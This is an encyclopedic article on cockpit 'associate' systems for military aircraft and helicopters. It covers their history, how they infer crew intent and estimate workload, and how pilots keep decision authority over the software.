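# Associate Systems for Military Aircraft and Helicopters: Decision Authority and Teamwork Between Pilot and Machine

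## What an associate system is and where the idea came from

An associate system is cockpit software that covers most of a crew member's tasks, can take the initiative, and generally follows the pilot's lead. It keeps track of the mission, infers what the crew is trying to do, and gives advice, rearranges the displays or carries out tasks itself. Governments and aircraft makers have worked on such systems since the 1980s, mostly as research prototypes, for fighters, attack helicopters and military transports. They wanted to relieve crews who received more information than they could use. An associate system can also add to the crew's work, because somebody has to read and check its advice and notice what it has changed.

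Suppose a two-seat attack helicopter is flying low towards an area its crew has to scout. One pilot is following the route on the map display and the other is talking on the radio when an unexpected enemy air-defence vehicle appears to one side. An autopilot keeps holding the height and heading the pilot set, even if they lead into the vehicle's range. A warning system detects the vehicle's radar, sounds a tone and puts a symbol on a display. The crew has to do everything else: cut short the radio call, find the right display pages, work out whether the vehicle can see them, get out of its way and report it.

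An associate responds to changes in what the crew has to do. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, a 1999 paper by Miller and Matthew Hannen of Boeing, gives an example from the US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate. Detecting a threat activates a task labelled "actions on contact", which can include an evasive manoeuvre, a sensor scan and a short report of the sighting. The software removes the route markings from the map and adds the threat and the area its weapons can reach. It zooms in on the ground nearby and calls up the sensor and flight pages. If the pilots have allowed it beforehand, it can also take over the report. A pilot could do nearly all of this by hand, but the associate does it for them in the few seconds when they have urgent flying to do.

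### What makes it an associate

The first large programme was the Pilot's Associate, which the US Air Force ran with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Banks and Lizza (1991), in *Pilot's Associate*, described the programme's product as a "cooperative, knowledge-based system", meaning software that reasons from stored expert knowledge and works with a person. That description would also fit much other software. Miller and Victor Riley gave a more specific definition in 1994, which Miller and Dorneich (2006) quote in their review of the field, *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*. It describes the relationship between human and machine as "mixed-initiative", meaning that either can start an action. The machine is subordinate to the human but semi-autonomous, and able to cover a full domain of tasks.

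Miller's 1999 definition is the easiest to apply to a real cockpit. Under it, an associate can do roughly the same range of things as a human expert in the job, takes the initiative when necessary but generally follows a human colleague's lead, and coordinates its activities over time. A route planner, however good, is not an associate if it can only plan routes, and neither is software that always waits for a command. Coordination is perhaps the hardest of these requirements to meet. John Retelle of DARPA and Michael Kaul of the BDM Corporation explained why in a 1985 talk, printed in the Transportation Research Board's *Artificial Intelligence and the Air Traffic Control System* (1986). They imagined a pilot with an engine on fire, unidentified radars tracking the aircraft, two missiles locked on and a controller asking for a change of course. Several separate expert programs would each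 have something urgent to report, and Retelle and Kaul asked, "Who gets to the pilot first?"

A tool, such as a paper map or a radio, does nothing until someone uses it. An assistant, in the sense Miller borrowed from Riley, may be very capable, but it serves a single function and doesn't take the operator's goals into account. Miller put the Army helicopter's advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment in this class. The associate was an additional layer of software that linked this equipment to a model of the crew's tasks. A fully autonomous system pursues the mission without following a pilot's lead. Miller and Dorneich recall that developers deliberately chose the word "associate" over "drone", "assistant", "coach" and other terms. They wanted a machine with some authority to start its own activity, or even to interrupt the pilot's, in order to serve goals it shared with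 the pilot.

Writers do not use these terms consistently. *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) calls the German system CAMA (Crew Assistant Military Aircraft) both an assistant and a kind of "electronic crewmember". CAMA follows the whole flight, tries to tell a pilot's mistake from a change of mind, and proposes new plans unprompted. By Miller's criteria it is an associate, though a restrained one. In the simulator, it moved the aircraft's controls when the pilot requested it.

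### Workload, awareness and authority

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited mental and physical capacity at a given time. Retelle and Kaul described a fighter pilot flying 200 feet above the ground at night when a radar control aircraft orders him out of one valley and into another. He could plan the new route at a desk without much difficulty, but at that height he must also stay clear of the terrain, and he cannot do the planning on a pad strapped to his knee.

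Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. A pilot who sees a radar symbol on the display has perceived the radar. He understands the situation if he knows that the radar guides missiles and that he is within their range, and he anticipates what comes next if he expects a launch as soon as he clears the next ridge. According to Retelle and Kaul, fighter pilots wanted their sensors to give them a ranked list of "who is going to kill me first".

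A crew can be well aware of its situation and still have far too much to do. Lenz and Onken's requirements for CAMA account for this. The system must guide the crew's attention to the most urgent task. If the crew then understands the situation but still cannot cope, the system must turn it into one the crew can handle normally. Improving awareness and reducing workload can conflict, because a display that improves awareness also gives the crew one more thing to look at.

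Initiative is starting a proposal or an action without waiting for a request. An associate takes the initiative if it offers a new route when the threat appears instead of waiting for the pilot to press a "replan" button. Miller and Dorneich count "Clippy", the paperclip that popped up in Microsoft Office to offer help, as the most widely deployed associate-like system up to that time, and they call it infamous.

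Decision authority is the right to decide what will happen, as distinct from the ability to make it happen. CAMA takes the initiative when it proposes a low-level route, but the crew keeps the authority because it can accept, change or reject the proposal. Authority can also vary between tasks. In the Army helicopter, the copilot, the software with the copilot's approval, or the software alone could handle the sighting report, depending on what the pilots had authorised.

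Being responsible means having to answer for the result. If a report goes out with the wrong position and another unit acts on it, the crew has to answer for it, whoever or whatever wrote the message. Miller and Dorneich argue from this that a pilot who is responsible for what the aircraft does must have the final authority over it. Their other reasons are that pilots were often unwilling to use associates in realistic settings unless they could control or at least override them, and that the laws of war, as Miller and Dorneich read them, require a human to authorise the use of force.

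Yet they also hold that some loss of control is inevitable if the machine is to save any work. A pilot who has to approve every step keeps full authority but may gain very little. Most of the design problem is deciding how much control to give up, over which tasks and on what terms. In publicity for an Army trade show, Boeing (1999) promised that the helicopter system "always keeps the pilot in charge" and that the pilot could reject any action it suggested. But Miller's paper, from inside the same programme, accepted that operators might sometimes have to give up some autonomy for a faster reaction. The pilot's power to reject actions applied to suggestions, and the software could be given some tasks to carry out without suggesting them first.

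### The programmes

Miller and Dorneich credit the idea of an associate for the pilot to work by John Reising in 1978. DARPA took it up in the 1980s as one of three applications of its Strategic Computing programme, alongside a self-driving land vehicle and aids for battlefield commanders. The Pilot's Associate therefore had two purposes. It was meant to help the pilot of a single-seat fighter manage information and make decisions and, as Rouse and Hummel (1987) explained in *The Pilot's Associate*, to test speech processing, knowledge-based software and parallel computing in a demanding application. Retelle and Kaul also hoped that stored expertise might help the many pilots who had never seen combat cope with their nerves in the first days of a war. The machine's exact role was still undecided. Strom (1985), in *Pilot's Associate*, proposed starting with the functions that a mission requires,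 working down to the decisions and actions, and only then dividing these between crew and computer.

Accounts of the programme's starting date differ. Miller and Dorneich give both 1985 and, quoting Banks and Lizza, February 1986. The later date fits the contract work better, because DARPA had received proposals but was still running the competition when Retelle and Kaul spoke on 23 October 1985. Cox (2009), in *A UAV Pilot's Associate*, also gives 1986 as the start, and 1992 as the end. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas each received about $40 million to develop a system in parallel. The plan called for a full-mission demonstration in a simulator in 1990, and both teams had completed one by 1991. Miller and Dorneich reported in 2006 that associate technologies were going into the F-22 fighter, but their source was a contractor's web page, and using those technologies does not mean that a working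 associate was in service.

*Rotorcraft Applications of DARPA's Pilot's Associate* (Merkel, 1987) was an early argument for a helicopter version. The Army later gave McDonnell Douglas, which soon merged with Boeing, a contract of about $80 million for the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate. For much of its duration, this was the Army's largest research and development programme. Miller described its goal as letting crews attend to all the relevant information and nothing else, without increasing their workload or reducing their situation awareness, two risks the designers evidently recognised.

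Sources disagree on when the helicopter programme began. Miller and Dorneich date the helicopter contract award to 1995, and Miller described a five-year contract. But the journalist Ramon Lopez, writing the year after the main flight tests, counted six years of development, and Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate data set for shift to UCAV program* also described the sixth and final year of work as just finished. Those accounts would put the start in 1993 or 1994. Miller and Dorneich's own bibliography supports the earlier start, because it lists a magazine "update" on the programme from March/April 1995 whose title already calls it the Army's largest science and technology programme.

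This associate first flew in October 1998, in a modified Apache Longbow, according to Boeing (1999) at the system's public debut the following July. By autumn 1999, the company was reporting more than 91 sorties from two months of testing at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Boeing had cautioned in July that the technology needed more tests before fielding. Lopez reported that the Army planned to install it in Apaches during their upgrade to the Longbow standard, but in November 2004 StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2004) still described the Army as "ready to install" it. With installation still pending some four years later, squadrons may never have flown with the complete system. Boeing did use parts of the work in an uncrewed combat aircraft and, with the Army, in later aids for ground crews and commanders.

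Germany's CAMA was designed for a different user, the transport crew that flies the first leg under air traffic control and then flies low through hostile territory to drop its load. Lenz and Onken's university in Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces, developed it with DaimlerChrysler Aerospace, the electronics firm ESG and the aerospace centre DLR. Air force transport pilots tested it in a simulator in 1997 and 1998. It flew on a DLR research aircraft in March 2000, and more flights were planned for that November.

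Britain and France also had programmes, called the Mission Management Aid and Copilote Electronique respectively. FlightGlobal's *How intelligent is the combat cockpit going to become?* grouped both with the American fighter programme as efforts to give aircrew better situation awareness and more tactical options, and attributed past difficulties partly to immature technology. British researchers later worked on the Cognitive Cockpit, which used bodily and brain measurements of the pilot's state as a core part of its design. It led to further work at the defence company QinetiQ. The national teams were in touch with one another. The US Air Force's Wright Laboratory, in cooperation with the British and German air forces, prepared a workshop report that anticipated combat aircraft with a crew of "one human and one electronic".

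Miller and Dorneich count more than 15 major programmes in at least five countries and conservatively estimate their total cost at $240 million. The two big American programmes account for about two-thirds of that cost.

### One seat or two

The pilot of a single-seat fighter has no crew to delegate to, so Retelle and Kaul described the Pilot's Associate as "a surrogate crew of sorts", a set of expert programs with rules modelled on a copilot, an electronic warfare officer and a flight engineer. It was meant to assist the pilot, not act in his place. But if two missiles were approaching and the pilot had to know which to dodge first and when, they expected the response to be partly or fully automatic. With only a few seconds to act, consulting the pilot can use up the time the system was supposed to save.

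An attack helicopter has two pilots who already share the work, so the associate joins an existing team. Any task may go to either pilot, the software or some combination of them, and the software must track what each pilot is doing. The same display change will not suit both pilots. When Miller's crew decides to fight, a weapons page may replace the flight page on the copilot's side, while the other pilot is still flying the aircraft. Pilots also settle a good deal by talking. If they swap jobs over the intercom without touching any switches, the software may keep helping the wrong one. As a partial remedy, the Army's cockpit gave each pilot a small panel that showed the main task the software currently attributed to the pilot, the copilot and itself, with buttons to correct it.

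## How the system follows the mission and infers what the crew intends

An associate can help at the right moment only if it keeps track of the outside world, the aircraft and the crew's current task. The two large American programmes divided this work among separate software modules. In the fighter programme, Banks and Lizza describe two "assessors" that worked out the state of the outside world and of the aircraft's own systems. Two planners responded to immediate threats and to their effects on the briefed mission plan, and an interface connected these modules to the pilot. The helicopter version had the same basic layout with more parts. Miller calls it the Cognitive Decision Aiding System and counts six modules, which is correct if battlefield assessment and target assessment are counted separately.

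| Job | Pilot's Associate | Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the outside world | Situation assessment | Data fusion; battlefield and target assessment |
| Assess the aircraft | System status | Internal situation assessment |
| Plan a response | Tactics planner; mission planner | Planners for routes, survivability, communications, sensors, attack and reconnaissance |
| Deal with the crew | Pilot-vehicle interface | Cockpit Information Manager |

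Suppose a radar warning receiver and a radio message from another unit both report the same air-defence vehicle. Data fusion merges the two reports into one symbol on the map, and the assessment software determines how the vehicle affects the mission. The route planner might then suggest a detour while the attack planner suggests a firing position. The Cockpit Information Manager selects what appears on each screen.

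These modules share two data stores. The Context Model holds the software's current estimate of the state of the aircraft and the world, and the Task Network holds its estimate of what the crew is doing now and will do next. Miller and Dorneich report that most associate programmes organised their software around an explicit model of this kind, usually of tasks. Such a model gave engineers and pilots a common language during development and made it easier to add new equipment or tactics later.

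### The task network

A task model is a machine-readable description of the crew's tasks, their order and conditions, and the ways of doing them. For the helicopter, the developers modelled essentially every task anyone could perform in the aircraft, with alternative methods for each. A designer also recorded what information each task required, which symbols or tones could convey it, and what the pilots preferred. Preparing for a flight then meant building a network that followed the mission's plan.

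In flight, each task in the network is expected, active or complete. An activation condition starts a task and a completion condition ends it. Either condition can depend on a pilot's action or on a change in the world that the Context Model has registered. For example, the flight towards the target area might become active when the helicopter passes its first route point and complete when it arrives. Each time the set of active tasks changes, the Cockpit Information Manager works out a new cockpit arrangement, although the crew only occasionally sees a difference.

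Writing all this down by hand is a lot of work, but Miller argues that helicopter operations suit the method. The Army has thought out its procedures at every level, from broad strategy to the individual mission, and trains pilots extensively in them, so a crew surprised by the enemy will probably respond with an action the Army has already named.

### From actions to intentions

As long as the crew keeps to the plan, the system can use the network to follow them with little guesswork. Intent estimation means inferring the crew's current goal or task from their actions and the situation. It matters most when they do something that is not in the plan.

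Engineers already had models of human performance that predicted what a pilot would do in a given situation. In the late 1980s, McCoy and Boys, in *A Performance Modelling Approach to Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, proposed running such a model backwards for the Pilot's Associate. The software would observe the pilot's stick and throttle inputs, switch presses, spoken commands and helmet-sight aiming. From these it would infer the procedure the pilot was following, then its purpose, then the situation that must have prompted it. It could compare that situation with the one the assessors had reported.

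In *Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems*, a report for NASA, Rouse and Hammer illustrate the method with the landing gear. A pilot who raises the gear may be climbing away after take-off, breaking off a landing to go round again, retracting gear that failed to lock so that he can lower it again, or preparing to land on the aircraft's belly. The Pilot's Associate stored such possibilities as a graph, with links from each action up to the plans that could explain it and from each plan up to the goals it served. Each link had a rule, and the one for a belly landing applied only if no more than one of the three landing gear legs worked, even after several attempts.

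To interpret a pilot's action, the software follows links from the action to plans and from plans to goals, using only links whose rules fit the present situation. When it reaches a plan or goal that is already active, it treats the action as part of what the pilot was already doing. Other links prevent incompatible plans, such as a normal landing and a low-thrust landing, from being active together. Each plan is also linked to the information it requires, which is how an inference about intent changes a display.

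*Assuring Human-Centeredness in Intelligent Rotorcraft Cockpits* (Andes, 1997) describes the helicopter's Crew Intent Estimator. The estimator used templates, stored patterns of the actions that typically belong to a plan. It compared the crew's actions and the events around them with the mission plan in the Task Network. If the crew seemed to be pursuing a different plan, it revised the network, and the displays changed accordingly.

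### Two minutes of a mission

Miller illustrates the process with about two minutes of a reconnaissance flight. At first the active task is "ingress", the flight into the area, and the map shows the route over a wide stretch of ground. Then an unexpected enemy appears. The mission plan did not include the task "actions on contact", but detecting an unexpected threat is one of the conditions that activate it, so the software can start it without inferring anything about the crew. The manoeuvre, sensor scan and sighting report then follow as its subtasks.

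After the detection, the crew may either slip away or fight. In Miller's scenario, the estimator infers that they mean to fight and activates "attack". This task consists of choosing a combat position, choosing weapons, engaging the targets and assessing the damage. The system recommends a combat position and opens a window that scores it on nine criteria. The window is large enough to cover the threats the crew is about to engage, so the software places it where it hides only less important symbols. After the attack, "egress" becomes active and the crew needs the route on the map again.

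If the threat is a group of soldiers firing rifles, the usual trigger for actions on contact never comes, because the helicopter has no sensor that can detect small-arms fire. But a pilot under fire manoeuvres evasively, swings a weapon round and talks on the radio. The estimator can match this pattern to its template and activate the task without a sensor detection. The crew then gets the right display pages, although the software presumably cannot mark an enemy on the map if nothing has located him.

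Boeing had built only part of this when it ran full-mission simulator tests in early 1998. Intent estimation worked only for actions on contact, so pilots had not yet tried the inferred change from contact to attack.

### Letting the crew see and correct the inference

The small task panel in the Army's cockpit shows pilots what the software has inferred about their intent, which they would otherwise see only through its consequences. Its four illuminated buttons, at the upper right of each pilot's main instruments, show the general mission context and the main task of each pilot and of the software. If a panel shows "attack" while the crew is trying to sneak past, a pilot can press a button and enter a different task. Miller describes this as new, because earlier associates gave pilots no direct way to see and change what the software had inferred. Miller and Dorneich liken the correction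 to telling a human copilot that you don't intend to attack and that he should stop helping you do so.

*A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 2013), which goes back to work in the late 1990s, distinguishes "keyhole" recognition, where the software watches someone getting on with the job, from "intended" recognition, where the person acts to make their purpose clear. Recognition in a cockpit is mostly the keyhole kind, since pilots don't move the controls to inform a computer. The buttons give them a simple way to state their purpose when it matters.

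The pilot still has to glance at the panel and press a button to make a correction, possibly when too busy to do either. The panel also shows only the top task for each party, so a mistake further down the list can go unnoticed until a display changes for no obvious reason.

### When the inference fails

McCoy and Boys point out that when a pilot does something unexpected, the software may have been wrong about his plan, or he may have skipped a step, made a mistake or been unaware of something. Depending on the reason, the system should revise its inference, supply the missing step, warn him or inform him. The action alone may not show which reason applies. A pilot who leaves the landing gear down after take-off seems to have forgotten it, but Rouse and Hammer note that he may have a hydraulic failure and intend to land immediately, in which case raising the gear for him would be a serious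 mistake.

Rouse and Hammer also warn against confusing what a pilot should be doing with what he is doing. A rule that recognises a low-thrust landing by looking for engine faults fails when a pilot practises such a landing with healthy engines. The software should check how much thrust he is using instead. Abandoned plans can also be hard to detect. If the pilot starts an incompatible plan, the software can delete the old one, but he may also drop a plan by not continuing with it. The software then needs some way to detect that he has stopped acting on it.

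Two goals can also call for the same actions. Goldman and colleagues give the example of an imaginary space station where an operator opens a panel and starts a generator. Increasing the power supply and raising the oxygen level both begin with these two steps, but the oxygen plan has one more, starting an oxygen generator. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, they are still equally likely after the first two steps.

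What the operator does not do next is evidence too. Goldman and colleagues assume that he picks each action at random from those currently open to him. Suppose he is also adjusting the temperature, and that he now checks the thermometer and then resets the thermostat. If he only wanted power, these were the only actions left, so each had a probability of 1. If he wanted oxygen, he could have started the oxygen generator instead on both occasions, so each had a probability of ½. The odds that he wanted power are now

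(1 × 1) : (½ × ½) = 4 : 1,

or 80%, even though he has done nothing more about power. Context changes the starting odds. If the oxygen level has just dropped, the oxygen plan is more likely from the beginning. The difficulty for a cockpit is that evidence of this kind takes time to build up, and the crew may want the right display before the two plans diverge.

An associate's own actions can mislead it about what the crew intends. If the associate sends the sighting report, it must not treat that report as a sign that the crew is following the reporting procedure. Goldman and colleagues' model separates the associate's actions from the crew's, but they offered a theory with a small test program and did not claim to have an efficient solution.

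Missing knowledge may be a bigger problem than faulty reasoning. Rouse and Hammer showed a retired Air Force pilot with 5,000 flying hours a 37-minute replay of a simulated mission, in which four fighters with the Pilot's Associate escorted eight fighter-bombers. He and the experimenter looked for anything questionable in the displays and found 22 problems. Only one came from a wrong number, although the software held more than 500 information requirements with five to ten parameters each. Nearly all the limits they found concerned things that nobody had put into the knowledge base. For instance, it could not represent the pilot's need to see where certain friendly aircraft were.

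This was one pilot and one mission, so it provides little evidence of how often such gaps occur. The pilot also knew the system very well. The live software would have run several times slower than real time, so he watched a recording and could not depart from the plan to see what the system would infer.

Even a complete network can become outdated if the mission changes. *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance* (2023) addresses this problem for helicopter crews who also direct uncrewed aircraft. It proposes giving the software a model of the available actions and their effects instead of a stored plan for every case. The software can then work out how a crew might pursue each possible goal from the present situation and compare this with what they are doing. The planning method allows for uncertainty about the environment and the course of the mission.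 *Plan and Goal Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance* (Künzel and Schulte, 2024) continues this work for tactical helicopter operations. Jamakatel, Morchedi and Kiam combine goal and plan recognition with a hierarchy of tasks in *FRICO*, a cockpit assistant for single-pilot flying.

Inference by planning should cope better with a new route or a lost aircraft, since nobody has to foresee the exact sequence of actions. But somebody still has to list the possible goals and describe the actions correctly. It also works best if pilots choose roughly what the planner would, which a pilot improvising under fire may not do.

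### Missed and false inferences

An estimator can miss an intention the crew has or infer one they don't have. Requiring more evidence reduces false inferences but causes more misses, or at least delays the help. The right balance depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

Suppose the software puts a probability p on the crew having begun actions on contact. Let M be the cost of failing to help if they have, and F the cost of "helping" if they haven't. Acting has the lower expected cost when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

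p > F / (F + M).

If a missed reaction is nine times as harmful as an unwanted display change, the software should act as soon as p exceeds 10%. But when p is just over 10%, about nine in ten of the changes will be wrong, and the crew has to put up with them. For the sighting report, a false report may do more harm than a missing one, because another unit could act on it before anyone corrects it. If F is nine times M, the threshold rises to 90%. A single threshold for all kinds of help would therefore make little sense.

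Pilots in the 1998 simulator tests thought the software usually recognised actions on contact, but it sometimes activated that task when they meant to continue past the threat. Miller reported plans to make the estimator more discriminating during a deliberate attack, or to inhibit the response to contact during one. Inhibiting the response would stop the software from treating an expected enemy as a surprise, but it might also suppress help with a second enemy that was unexpected.

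Designers can also make the software's mistakes less disruptive. Miller and Dorneich recommend designing for these mistakes, for example by announcing a display change before it happens or letting the user return quickly to the previous display. This lowers F, so the software can offer help on weaker evidence. However, an announcement gives the user one more thing to read, so it only makes sense if unwanted changes are a real nuisance.

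### Where the task knowledge comes from

The developers of the Pilot's Associate first collected pilots' knowledge on paper forms, then had to modify and restructure it considerably before the software performed adequately. Rouse and Hammer say that the engineers rarely asked the experts whether these changes were suitable. Most associate programmes considered letting the software learn, but few had the money to try it. Miller and Dorneich mention one exception, a 1992 project to learn new plans from examples of pilots' behaviour.

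A hand-written model covers only what its writers thought of, but people can inspect it. When a pilot objects to a display, an engineer can trace it back to the information requirement that produced it, the plan that called for the information, and the rule that activated the plan. The same situation also produces the same inference each time, so a crew can learn what to expect. Checking the rules against one another can still miss gaps, because consistent rules may contain nothing about the aircraft the pilot is escorting.

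Cameras offer another way to follow a task. DARPA's Perceptually-enabled Task Guidance programme pursued software that uses a head-worn camera to watch a person's work, recognise the current step and give guidance on the next one. In a cockpit, such software could notice actions that the aircraft's computers do not record, such as reading a paper checklist or reaching towards a switch. The associate could then observe more of what the crew does without necessarily understanding why. Even if a camera identified the hand on the landing gear lever perfectly, there would still be four possible explanations for raising the gear.

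Recognition learned from video is also harder to check because it usually contains no readable rule that an engineer can trace and correct. Testers instead have to sample its behaviour across different crews, lighting and clothing. It might work reliably in a bright simulator but less well with a gloved hand at night. It therefore seems better suited to supplying evidence to a task model than to replacing one.

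Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, can turn manuals into draft task descriptions much faster than engineers with paper forms, and could include rare emergencies that a small team might never get to. FlightGlobal reported in 2026 on a tablet-based aid from the US Air Force and Stanford University that searches manuals and emergency procedures within seconds, though the researchers were still analysing its flight trials. But finding the right procedure is different from inferring which one the pilot is following. Manuals mostly describe what a pilot should do, so a task model drawn from them could easily repeat the mistake in the low-thrust landing rule.

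A language model can also produce a step that sounds right but is wrong, and a small change in the wording of a request can change its answer. Both faults matter less on the ground, where engineers and pilots could check and correct a draft before loading a static version into the aircraft. That version would be as predictable and traceable as a network written by hand. Reviewers would still have to look for omissions, and the static version would become outdated in flight like any other plan. Running the language model during the mission might help with situations that fit no template, but nobody could review a new inference before it reached the crew. It would then be safer to ask the pilots whether the inferred task is correct than to rearrange their displays around it.

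## How the system estimates workload

Once an associate has inferred what the crew is doing, it must judge whether they can cope by estimating how heavy their workload is and which tasks are causing it. A single overall score can show that a pilot is overloaded, but not which demands to reduce. Suppose the software rates two pilots at 8 out of 10, one listening to two radios and the other studying a map while flying low by hand. A spoken warning would suit the pilot with the map, whose ears are free, but the pilot with the radios might miss it.

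Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, argue that an associate must identify why the workload is high. They built their associate for military helicopter crews while working at the Bundeswehr University Munich, which had also helped develop CAMA.

### Adding up the demands of each task

The Munich software records where a pilot looks, which buttons and controls he uses, and what he says. It compares these observations with its task model to infer his activity, the set of elementary tasks he is performing at that moment. One glance can belong to several tasks, so the software weighs the evidence and counts a task as under way when the support for it exceeds 50%.

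For each task, the task model also stores a demand vector, a list of eight numbers. Four cover perception (visual-spatial, visual-verbal, auditory-spatial and auditory-verbal), two cover thinking (spatial and verbal), and two cover responding (by hand and by voice). For example, following a contour on a map is a spatial demand, while reading a radio frequency is a verbal one.

Adding these numbers up is not enough, because some tasks combine more easily than others. Multiple resource theory, developed by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, holds that people have several limited mental capacities. Two tasks interfere more if they draw on the same one. Wickens published a way to calculate this in 2002, and Horrey and Wickens, in *Multiple Resource Modeling of Task Interference in Vehicle Control*, applied it to drivers. Let aᵢ be the demand of task A on capacity i, bⱼ the demand of task B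 on capacity j, and mᵢⱼ the conflict between those two capacities. Then

demand = Σ aᵢ + Σ bⱼ

conflict = Σ mᵢⱼ, over every pair in which aᵢ and bⱼ are both above zero

total interference = demand + conflict.

The values of mᵢⱼ form the conflict matrix and range from 0, for capacities that two tasks can share perfectly, to 1, for those they cannot share at all, such as speech when both tasks need a spoken reply. Horrey and Wickens use 0.2 as the minimum because doing two tasks at once always causes some interference. Their version divides vision slightly differently from the Munich one, into focal vision for recognising objects and symbols and ambient vision for sensing space.

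As an illustration, take a pilot flying on instruments who receives a message. The demand numbers here are invented. Flying takes 2 units of focal vision, 1 of spatial thinking and 1 of manual response, which makes 4. The message takes 2 units of perception and 1 of verbal thinking, which makes 3, whether he reads it or hears it. The total demand is 7 either way. The conflict depends on how the message arrives, as these values from Horrey and Wickens's matrix show:

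| Message draws on | Conflict with focal vision | With spatial thinking | With manual response | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal vision, if read | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Hearing words, if heard | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Verbal thinking, in both cases | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Reading the message gives 7 + 1.9 + 1.5 = 10.4, and hearing it gives 7 + 1.1 + 1.5 = 9.6. The difference looks small because the raw demand figure is larger than the conflict figure. When Horrey and Wickens compare a set of task combinations, they rescale both figures to run from 0 to 1 before adding them.

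In a test of the model, 25 people in a driving simulator read back phone numbers that they either saw on one of two displays or heard. Across nine combinations of road and presentation, the model accounted for 85% of the variation in how much driving slowed the replies. It also accounted for 98% of the variation in reactions to road hazards, though from only three data points, and almost none of the variation in lane keeping. The drivers had maintained their steering at the expense of the other tasks. A pilot might do the same, so steady flying is weak evidence of spare capacity.

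The model ranks combinations of tasks but does not predict how much worse someone will perform, and choosing its numbers takes expertise. It does, however, identify the causes of high workload. In one of Brand and Schulte's simulated missions, a heavily laden helicopter took off with enemy troops approaching. The software inferred that the pilot was flying the take-off while locating the helicopter on the map, two tasks that draw heavily on visual-spatial perception and spatial thinking. He had not finished the after-take-off checklist, which also activates the electronic warfare equipment. With this information, the associate could relieve him of a specific task.

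A stored demand vector describes the task, so it is the same for a rested pilot and an exhausted one. The sum can also fall because a busy operator has dropped some tasks. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describes studies of air traffic controllers who, when they had many aircraft to handle, attended only to safety and stopped considering fuel economy. An estimate based only on current activity could make such a controller appear to have less to do. The Munich system guards against this by comparing the activity with the plan, which reveals tasks that are due but that nobody is doing.

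### Predicting a peak

The software also uses the plan to estimate future workload. Brand and Schulte's system breaks each coming stage of the mission into elementary tasks, marks those the crew has completed, and schedules the rest using the durations and constraints in the task model. It then combines the demand vectors of all the tasks that overlap at each moment in the resulting timeline. The software predicts a workload peak wherever the result exceeds a set threshold.

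In one mission the commander, who was also directing uncrewed aircraft, forgot to have the next leg of the helicopter's route scouted. He was still busy with another aircraft's reconnaissance. The timeline showed that he would have to plan the forgotten task while that work continued, and that the combined demand would exceed the threshold. The system could therefore act on the forgotten task and the coming overload together.

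If the crew has neglected a task, the software can use the same calculation to check whether they could manage it at the same time as their current tasks. It adds the neglected task's vector to those of the current tasks. The result helps determine whether a reminder is enough.

A prediction of this kind can only be as accurate as the schedule it is based on. The software cannot predict a system failure or a sudden threat, which are often the events that overload a crew. As Rauffet points out, an operator who falls behind also comes under more time pressure, so a forecast made before the delay will probably be too low.

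### Measuring the pilot

Sensors on the body can show how a person is responding to the work, including effects that no task list contains. The Cognition Monitor, the part of Britain's Cognitive Cockpit that assessed the pilot's state, was designed around this idea. Taylor, Brown and Dickson, in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, describe four kinds of information that it combined:

- physiological measures, including the brain's electrical activity (recorded from the scalp as an electroencephalogram, or EEG), heart activity, eye movements, breathing, and the temperature and electrical properties of the skin
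- behaviour, such as the pilot's use of the controls
- the pilot's own assessment of the workload
- context, such as the aircraft's attitude and altitude, the threats around it and the G-forces on the pilot.

The monitor was meant to use these inputs to estimate, among other things, visual, auditory, motor and overall workload, alertness, and stress. It was also meant to detect drowsiness or the onset of unconsciousness under high G, neither of which would show up in a demand vector.

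Bodily signals are ambiguous without context. A pilot's heart may beat faster because he is thinking hard, frightened or pulling G. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a pilot working on a digital map while the aircraft accelerates nose-down. The forces on his inner ear make this feel like level flight, and with his head down he cannot see the horizon. The aircraft's data show the dive, and his use of the map shows where his attention is. The EEG may also show closely coordinated activity in the areas at the back of the head that process visual and spatial information. Together, these signs suggest that he has little capacity left to notice another visual warning. The EEG alone would not show that he was descending or which task was occupying him.

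### How well the sensors work in flight

Most EEG research on pilots takes place in simulators. *Monitoring pilots' mental workload in real flight conditions using multinomial logistic regression* (Haseeb, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed recordings from a real light aircraft. Each pilot first watched an instructor fly a circuit of the airfield, which counted as low workload, and then flew one himself, which counted as high. From two-second stretches of EEG, the software identified the right circuit 84.6% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing, but at that rate it would still make four or five errors a minute.

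Accuracy also varied widely between pilots. It was about 98% for one and 60% for another, although the software had been trained separately on each pilot's data. Live control based on the EEG alone would be hard to justify for the pilot at 60%.

Even 84.6% may be too high. The easy circuit always came first, so anything that changed over time, such as fatigue or the contact between electrode and skin, could have helped the software tell the two circuits apart. Flying also involves more arm movement than watching, and muscle activity disturbs an EEG, so the software may have partly detected movement instead of mental effort. Haseeb and colleagues also chose their classifier by comparing 15 on the same recordings, and had not yet tested it on new flights. An earlier analysis of the recordings reached only about 70%.

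Engine vibration and electromagnetic interference add further noise. The team used six dry electrodes, which need no gel and so are practical for daily flying, but their signal is weaker relative to the noise. The team discarded the data from five of the 22 pilots, mostly because of synchronisation problems. Conditions in a light aircraft flying circuits are also gentle compared with those in a low-flying attack helicopter or a fighter in a hard turn.

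Newer work has not settled the question. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers*, used a desktop simulator and found only a few earlier studies from real flights. The best of those real-flight studies reached 91.67% in distinguishing three levels of workload, but it included only ten pilots.

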